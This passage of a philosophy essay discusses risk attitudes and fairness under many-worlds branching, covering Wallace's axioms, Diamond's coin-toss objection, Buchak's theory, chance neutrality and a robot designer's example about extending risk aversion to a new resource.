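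Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that this ignores fairness. Suppose two people have equal claims to something that only one can have. If their utilities count equally, a sum gives the same value to choosing either person directly and to tossing a coin. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both people a chance. *Risk* describes a similar example by Mark Machina, in which a mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She slightly prefers giving it to Ben, but would rather toss a coin than choose either child directly. If a and b are the utilities of Abbie and Ben getting the treat, the coin toss is worth (a + b)/2, which can't be greater than both a and b.

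Those who side with Harsanyi can answer, as Papineau and Rowe do for a single world, that the chance doesn't help the child who loses. The usual defence of Independence is similarly that the outcomes of a lottery exclude one another, so what would have happened under one shouldn't affect how good another is.

If the mother's coin is a quantum device, both outcomes occur, so this defence no longer works and Wallace must rely on diachronic consistency instead. If the mother prefers tossing the coin to giving Abbie the treat, she seems to have the same reason to toss it again after Abbie has won. She could say that Abbie's winning a fair toss is a different outcome from Abbie's being given the treat. But if the toss is fair because Ben wins in other branches, no act can make Abbie win a fair toss in every branch.

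A concave utility function can express some concern about inequality. The agent with square-root utility prefers $30 in every branch to $100 in half of them and nothing in the rest. It may prefer this because extra money matters less to a successor who already has some, because it disliked risk before its conversion, or because it minds some successors having so much less than others. We can't tell which from its choices among these acts. This is why Wallace could answer many of Price's examples by changing the agent's utilities.

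But a utility function can't represent a concern for how one branch compares with the others. Whatever its shape, it can't make an agent prefer the equal will for Price's seven children unless it ranks $1,000 above $1,100.

Buchak's theory doesn't support this preference either, because r always gives some value to an improvement. An agent that follows the theory may care less about raising the best-off successors than the worst-off, but it will never turn down extra money for some successors when the others lose nothing. Caution about risk therefore corresponds at most to a moderate dislike of inequality.

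### Whether agreement on gambles is enough

Requiring the agent's new preferences to match its old ones over gambles, as well as over sure outcomes, seems to fix its attitude to risk. If the agent used to maximise expected utility and now treats a branch of weight w as it used to treat a chance of w, its old choices determine its utilities up to the choice of zero and unit. An agent that valued an even chance of $100 at $25 will also put a value of $25 on an act that yields $100 in branches with half the total weight and nothing in the rest.

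Agreement on gambles creates a different problem for someone like Bob. If his caution came from squaring probabilities, he can keep it only by squaring branch weights, which violates diachronic consistency. He must give up either his old attitude to risk or one of Wallace's axioms. Wallace showed that believers in many worlds and believers in objective chance make the same bets, but his result covers only people who already maximise expected utility.

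Even an agent that maximised expected utility needs a reason to treat weights as chances. Alice avoided the coin flip because the second $50 would do little for her. That is still true of each of her successors, so she can reasonably carry over her concave utility. Another person may have made the same bets as Alice because they hated not knowing whether they would end up with nothing. If they now think both outcomes are certain, that reason no longer applies. They might decide to average dollars and value the branching act at $50, or discover that they dislike leaving a successor with nothing even more than they disliked the risk.

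Some people may also have cared about chances in themselves. In *How Valuable are Chances?*, Stefánsson and Bradley examine Chance Neutrality, the principle that once we take it as given that something happens, or that it doesn't, we should be indifferent to how likely it was. They prove that this principle, together with the Principal Principle, implies that the value of a lottery is linear in the chances, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. Someone who accepts the Principal Principle but doesn't value lotteries linearly must therefore care about chances as well as outcomes. If they come to believe in many worlds, they have to decide whether branch weights have what they valued in chances.

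An agent could even have one attitude to risk when it is ignorant of a fact and another when it branches. Bets on unknown digits of pi are still ordinary gambles, and the agent could value an even chance of winning $100 on one at $25 while valuing the equal-weight spin payment at $50. Wallace's axioms don't forbid this, because they concern an agent that knows the quantum state of its branch. Ruling it out would require a further principle that an agent should treat ignorance and branching alike. An agent that expects to see only one outcome could easily accept this principle, but one that thinks of branching as dividing goods among its successors may see no reason to.

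Colthurst made the same point about artificial agents without mentioning branches. Suppose a designer programs a robot to be risk-averse about a resource X, so that it prefers a guaranteed amount of X to an even chance of twice as much. The robot later discovers a resource Y that its old model didn't include. Being risk-averse about X doesn't make it risk-averse about Y. If the robot learns that it can exchange Y for X at a fixed rate, it has a reason to treat them alike. Otherwise its old preferences don't determine how it should treat risks with Y, and Colthurst thinks no answer is right in advance. A designer who hasn't considered the question may find that the robot takes risks with Y that it would never take with X.
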